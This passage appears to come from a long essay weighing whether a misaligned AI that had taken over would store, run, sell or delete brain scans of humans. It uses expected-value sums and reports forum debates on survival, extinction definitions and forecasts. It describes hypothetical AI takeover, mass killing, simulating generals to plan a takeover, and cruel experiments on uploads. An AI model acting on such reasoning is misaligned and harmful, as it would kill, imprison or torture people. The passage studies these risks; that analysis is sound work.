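For every remote chance that an archive helps the AI, there may be an equally remote chance that it harms the AI. Let *p* be the chance that the archive brings a gain G, and *r* the chance that it causes a loss H. The AI should keep existing snapshots if:

**pG > rH + S**

The storage term S is so small that a one-in-10⁴⁰ chance of a gain could outweigh it, but an equal chance of an equally large loss would cancel that gain. The AI then has to compare the probabilities of the gain and the loss, which nobody knows how to estimate.

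The first half of Turchin's reply to this objection is that the AI can make the risk of keeping people as low as it likes. This argument works better for stored data than for living people. To make living people safer, the AI has to watch them, restrict them or make itself invulnerable to them, and they may look for ways around each precaution, which stored data can't do. Suppose that each safeguard weighs a tonne and independently cuts the chance of theft by 90%. Forty safeguards would weigh 40 tonnes and reduce the chance to one in 10⁴⁰. If a theft would lower the AI's success by a billionth, the remaining risk would be equivalent to losing about 300 kilograms.

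But the safeguards would probably not be independent, because the same AI would have designed them all. If there were a one in a trillion chance that a single mistake defeated every safeguard, the expected loss would be about 3 × 10³⁰ kilograms, or 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. Adding more safeguards of the same kind would not reduce this loss, so the AI could make the risk very small but not arbitrarily small.

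Securing the archive also makes it less useful. A store sealed inside an asteroid, with no power or transmitter, is hard to steal, but the AI cannot study or sell it there. The AI keeps most of the option value because it can unseal the store when it finds a use, but doing so brings back the risk of theft.

Theft is also irreversible, contrary to the second half of Turchin's reply, that only deletion is. Once a rival has a copy, the AI cannot remove the danger by deleting its own. The AI would therefore have to weigh one permanent loss against another. But deletion is certain to destroy the archive's value, while theft may never happen. That favours waiting, as long as the AI believes the archive is more likely to help it than to harm it.

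Turchin says the main reasons to kill humans, which are to use their atoms and to remove the danger they pose, matter only early in an AI's growth. This seems right about living people, who could threaten a young AI but not one that had spread across a galaxy. But the danger from keeping an archive of copies could grow over time, because the strongest potential thieves are alien civilizations that the AI might not meet for hundreds of millions of years.

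If the AI instead ignored all very small probabilities, it would disregard both the chance of finding buyers for the archive and the risk of thieves. It would still have a definite use for about 20 tonnes of the archive's material and no reason to keep the archive, so it would delete it if it made a decision at all.

### If the AI does nothing

Indifference leads to different outcomes for different people, depending on what happens when the AI takes no interest in them:

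| The person's situation | What happens without further action |
|---|---|
| Living on land the AI wants | The person dies and the brain decays |
| Dead, with a frozen brain | The brain thaws when the coolant runs out |
| In a running simulation with no saved states | Each new state overwrites the last |
| In a simulation with saved states | The saved states remain until the AI reuses the memory or the hardware fails |
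| Already scanned | The snapshot remains, on the same terms |

The AI would have to act to preserve a living person as a snapshot, but a state it has already saved needs no further action for as long as its storage lasts. Even when someone deletes a file from a hard disk, the computer usually just marks the space as free, and the data remains until something overwrites it. So an AI that had simulated a million generals to plan its takeover might still hold some of them centuries later because it had never needed that space for anything else.

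This kind of survival depends on spare memory. A young AI has little, so it would probably overwrite the generals within days. A mature AI has far more, but it will also have a use for all of it if its goals are as open-ended as Yudkowsky expects. He adds that even a lazy AI might build tools or successors that are not lazy, because that would take the least effort. One of those successors could well reclaim the unused storage.

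Memory also wears out, and even an error-correcting code would eventually fail without repairs. The saved generals would then last only if the AI's routine maintenance happened to cover them. If the AI checked what each store contained before repairing it, it would let them decay after the first inspection. If it repaired all its memory automatically, it might preserve them for billions of years without ever deciding to.

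## Whether the AI would stop at storage, and whether storage is survival

Copies of humans that survive only because an AI never cleared its memory would probably stay dormant, since the AI would have no use for them. An AI with a definite reason for keeping humans might do more than keep dormant copies, and some reasons would lead it to let people live instead of storing them.

### What each reason selects

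| Why the AI keeps humans | What it would want | Would dormant copies of everyone do? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for people's wishes | Living people, and uploads of those who agree | No, unless people chose it |
| Dislike of killing | Living people, with as few resources as they can survive on | No, because scanning kills them |
| Fondness for human-like things | Running copies or substitutes | No |
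| A wish that humanity not vanish | Everyone's genome and a few thousand snapshots | Yes, but it needs far fewer |
| Curiosity | Detailed snapshots of a few thousand to a few million people, run when a question comes up | Yes, but it needs far fewer |
| Sale to civilizations it might meet | Untouched copies | Yes |
| Bargains with distant civilizations that like humans | People who are living well | Probably not |
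| Caution about simulators | Living people | Only if simulators reward archives |

The AI would have a reason to keep an untouched archive of all 8 billion people only if it hoped to sell the copies and expected some buyers to want everyone.

Disliking killing is different from liking humans. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, gains 10 from each star it gives to humans and gains 1,000 from each star it uses itself. It would spare people but give them nothing beyond what they need. The commenter thought this AI would slow its industry to avoid killing 8 billion people. But avoiding those deaths is worth only 8 million stars to it, and at Ord's rate it would lose that many by waiting about a quarter of an hour. It wouldn't build shelters or stop to scan people if either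 took longer than that.

An AI could also have several of these motives at once. It can't scan a person and leave them alive in their own body, but about 60 million people die each year anyway. An AI that respected people's wishes and wanted a sample of 3 million could scan consenting people as they died, and might finish within a few weeks. Wanting snapshots is therefore a reason to kill people only if the AI is in a hurry or wants to scan everyone.

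### Whether an AI would store people but not let them live

Greenblatt doubts that an AI would scan people and then refuse to let them live. He said this in 2024 in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba's post on how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would argue for shutting down frontier AI development. MIRI was warning that misaligned AI would kill everyone. Greenblatt wanted it either to say that AI would kill a high fraction of humanity, or to defend the claim that AIs would keep only some brain scans for aliens. He thinks keeping people physically alive takes little more effort than scanning them, so anyone who finds scanning plausible should find survival plausible too.

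Greenblatt later expanded his argument by considering an AI that is willing to give people what they want as long as this takes only a tiny share of its resources. If people still end up as uploads, they may have wanted to be uploads, in which case it is misleading to say that the AI killed them. Or keeping them alive may have taken too many of the AI's resources. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but somewhat implausible, because the main obstacles to keeping people alive, such as a war that the AI can win only by mass killing, would also get in the way of scanning them. Another commenter agreed that a preference strong enough to make the AI save brain states should be strong enough to make it leave people physically alive, especially if they strongly want to live.

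Levin criticises a related scenario, in which the AI's industry kills billions of people by accident and the rest survive. He argues that this needs a "Goldilocks-level" preference for human life, strong enough for the AI to take power without killing but too weak to stop it from killing billions as a side effect. An AI that scanned people out of concern but wouldn't shelter them would need a similarly precise preference. On Greenblatt's estimates, uploading everyone takes about a trillionth of the AI's resources, and sheltering them probably takes less than 20 trillionths. The share the AI was willing to devote to people would have to fall between those two figures. If that share could be anywhere from a billionth of a trillionth of its resources to all of them, with each factor of ten equally likely, the chance of this is about 6 percent.

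Duleba thought it implausible that future systems would keep humans physically alive, because whatever they were trying to do, there would almost certainly be a better way than running "Matrix-like human body farms". A commenter objected that the claim was that the AI, or someone with bargaining power over it, might care about humans, not that humans would be useful. That is a fair account of Greenblatt's position, and a good argument about AIs that care what people want. But Duleba's point still holds for an AI that wants the information, either because it is curious or because it hopes to sell humans, since it doesn't need the bodies if it has good enough snapshots.

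In 2025 a commenter under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that leaving people exactly as they are is a very narrow target, even for an AI with some kindness. The AI could reasonably upload people because it thought it knew better than they did what they would want after a month's thought. The commenter wasn't sure that most people would choose to stay in their bodies once they understood the alternative. Greenblatt answered that it would be natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who regard it as death, unless there were no better options, and that respecting their view would take few extra resources.

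Much of this disagreement is about motives. Greenblatt expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to satisfy their preferences, and an AI with that wish has little reason to stop at storage. The commenter was thinking largely of trade, where a dormant copy is easier to sell to a wide range of buyers. An AI that wants something to sell would store people for that purpose, not as a compromise between killing and sparing them.

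Human resistance is another reason for storage. Levin expects people to fight desperately if they see that the oceans are about to boil, and he thinks the AI would then either lose or exterminate them. He sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the survivors cause so little trouble that the AI lets them live. Dormant copies cannot resist, so an AI that liked people slightly but feared them might store them even if it would not shelter them alive.

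### Whether the copies would stay dormant

One commenter saw almost no chance of the AI meeting an alien AI that cared about humans, and concluded that uploads paused until then were as good as dead. Greenblatt agreed that copies nobody ever restarts count as dead. But he expected the AI to run any copies it made if it had "literally any motive" to do so, because running some of them would take so few resources.

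The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a computer updates each of a person's 10¹⁵ connections a thousand times a second, and each update takes a million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. Running all 8 billion people would then draw about 23 terawatts. That is roughly 400 billion times what the archive needs, but only about one part in 16 trillion of the Sun's output. The AI could also run a duplicate and keep the original snapshot unchanged for a possible sale.

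Still, an AI with a motive for running some people need not have one for running everyone. A curious AI might run a few thousand and never restart the rest, who would then be dead by Greenblatt's definition. An AI that stored people only to sell them might not run anyone, since it would gain nothing from doing so before it found a buyer. An archive is therefore most likely to stay dormant if the AI is interested only in trade, or has lost the interest that led it to make the snapshots.

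### When an upload counts as a death

Greenblatt does not count an upload as a death if the person agreed to it or would be fine with it on reflection, but he does if they would object because of what happens to them afterwards. He also counts a change as a death if the person would consider it as bad as death, or if it turns them into someone very different without their informed consent. For example, he would count everyone as dead if an AI rewired their brains to make them approve of the AI.

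This definition depends on a judgement that a dormant person cannot make. To find out whether they would accept being an upload, the AI would have to run them or predict their answer, and it could influence that answer. The commenter who defended storage described an AI that lets people choose between death, a poor life in a shelter and a far more comfortable life as an upload. Most people might choose the upload, but the commenter called this ambiguous consent at best. Greenblatt agreed that such cases were messy. He was inclined not to call uploading death if people would be fine with it on reflection.

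MIRI's warning that AI would kill everyone relied on a biological definition of survival, so the possibility that an AI would keep brain scans did not change the wording. A MIRI staff member wrote in a comment on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI would not be comfortable making this claim if it thought AI was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive. Greenblatt partly agreed, saying it was fine to describe an AI as killing literally everyone if it kept scans of some people and sold them to aliens, but he wanted MIRI to mention the scans in some places.

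Soares called these outcomes "death-flavored" in a Twitter reply to Greenblatt and regarded the topic as a tangent. He asked whether you have died if aliens buy several copies of you, if you wake up in an alien zoo billions of years later, or if aliens distort your mind before restoring you.

Greenblatt's definition covers the distorted mind, since he counts a drastic change made without consent as death. It is less clear about several copies. If one buyer gives you a good life and another gives you a terrible one, one copy may be glad of the upload and the other may not, but a forecaster has to count you as either alive or dead. The long wait is also a problem, because Greenblatt counts extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of the takeover. A person who has been dormant for 300 years is dead if nobody ever restarts them, but perhaps not if a buyer restarts them 500 million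 years later, so nobody could settle the forecast until then.

### What the definition does to a forecast

Suppose that an AI takeover affects everyone in the same way, with these invented probabilities:

- 40 percent: people stay alive.
- 10 percent: the AI uploads everyone and runs them in conditions they accept.
- 10 percent: it runs them in conditions they reject.
- 15 percent: it stores everyone and nobody ever restarts them.
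- 25 percent: it keeps no snapshots.

The chance of extinction then depends on what the forecaster means by it.

| What counts as extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| No human is biologically alive | 60% |
| Everyone is dead by Greenblatt's definition | 50% |
| No human will ever have another experience | 40% |
| Nobody could restore any human | 25% |

Two forecasters could agree on every event and still give estimates of 25 and 60 percent.

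Forecasts of extinction can also differ from forecasts of deaths. If the AI kept 3 million people as contented uploads and deleted everyone else, more than 99.9 percent of people would be dead, but Greenblatt would not call it extinction because some humans would still be alive by his definition.

The same difficulty affects published forecasts. Levin gives a 29 percent chance of either outright extinction or a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. His figures give that result if takeover covers the 29 and 8 percent cases, nearly everyone dies in the former and half of people die in the latter:

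**(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89**

Levin does not say how he would count stored people. Suppose that in a third of the cases that make up the 29 percent, the AI uploaded everyone and they were content. By Greenblatt's definition those people would be alive, and the expected share of deaths would fall to about 63 percent, though just as many human bodies would have died.

In 2024 Greenblatt put the chance of extinction at 20 percent if misaligned AI took full control, and in his 2025 notes he put it at about 25 percent. He first said in the comments that counting people uploaded without informed consent as dead would make little difference to his numbers. He later commented that the details of what counts as extinction might matter a lot, and that uncertainty about them explained much of the change in his views. So his estimates don't reliably indicate how many people an AI would leave physically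 alive.

### What could happen to an archived person

A dormant person experiences nothing, so a wait of a billion years would seem to them like no time. If nobody ever restarts them, being stored is no better or worse for them than being deleted. Whether storage is good for them depends on who runs them and why.

A kind buyer might restore the stored people to something like their old lives, perhaps with their families and a rebuilt Earth. The MIRI staff member thought this very unlikely. They gave about even odds that the AI would store no human brain states for long. If it did store some for trade, they gave less than a 1 percent chance that it would meet willing aliens and that the trade would lead to a flourishing human civilization. If every long-term archive were for trade, the overall chance of that outcome would be below about half a percent. Greenblatt is much more optimistic about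 outsiders who care about humans, but he expects them to pay mainly for people to stay alive.

A buyer who was only curious might keep people as exhibits. They could be comfortable but have no say in where they lived, whom they met or whether the buyer switched them off. Another participant in the 2024 thread imagined an AI running people as pets for one day every billion years, while they had insane experiences, and doubted that anyone would find this a reassuring alternative to extinction.

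People might also suffer without anyone intending it. An AI that wanted to know how humans respond to threats could run the same person through thousands of frightening situations, and one that reran the twentieth century would put people through its wars. Greenblatt's point that running copies takes very few resources applies to these experiments as well as to rescues. Deliberate cruelty is also possible, for instance if a rival used stolen copies to make threats.

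Kaj Sotala, who also took part in the 2024 discussion, thought most reasonable people would consider it equivalent to death or worse to survive as brain scans that someone might treat cruelly. Habryka replied that Greenblatt was describing something quite different, in which humans might get a solar system or two and have decent lives, and he thought the difference mattered a good deal. But he saw a risk that an AI would torture its uploads, and said that if this was the only reason humans still existed, he would be comfortable leaving their survival out of the discussion.

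Some people would reject even a comfortable existence as an upload. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes expected many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, to prefer a fairly painless death to being uploaded and traded to aliens for a zoo. Someone who thinks an upload is only a copy might not fear for themselves but could still object to creating a being with their memories who would suffer.

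For someone who would regard the restored person as themselves, the choice can be written as a comparison. Let *g* be the chance of a good life after storage and V its value to them, and let *h* be the chance of a terrible one and H how bad it would be. If deletion counts as zero, storage is better when:

**gV > hH**

If *g* is 1 percent and *h* is 0.1 percent, storage is better unless the terrible life is more than ten times as bad as the good one is good. It could easily be that bad, since a computer can run someone for thousands of years without letting them die. A good life could last just as long, so length alone doesn't favour deletion. But someone who believes no amount of happiness can make up for torture would prefer deletion however small *h* was.

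Selling copies makes *h* harder to limit, because the AI could not take them back from a buyer who mistreated them. One civilization might restore a person to a good life while a second exhibits the same person and a third uses them as a test subject.
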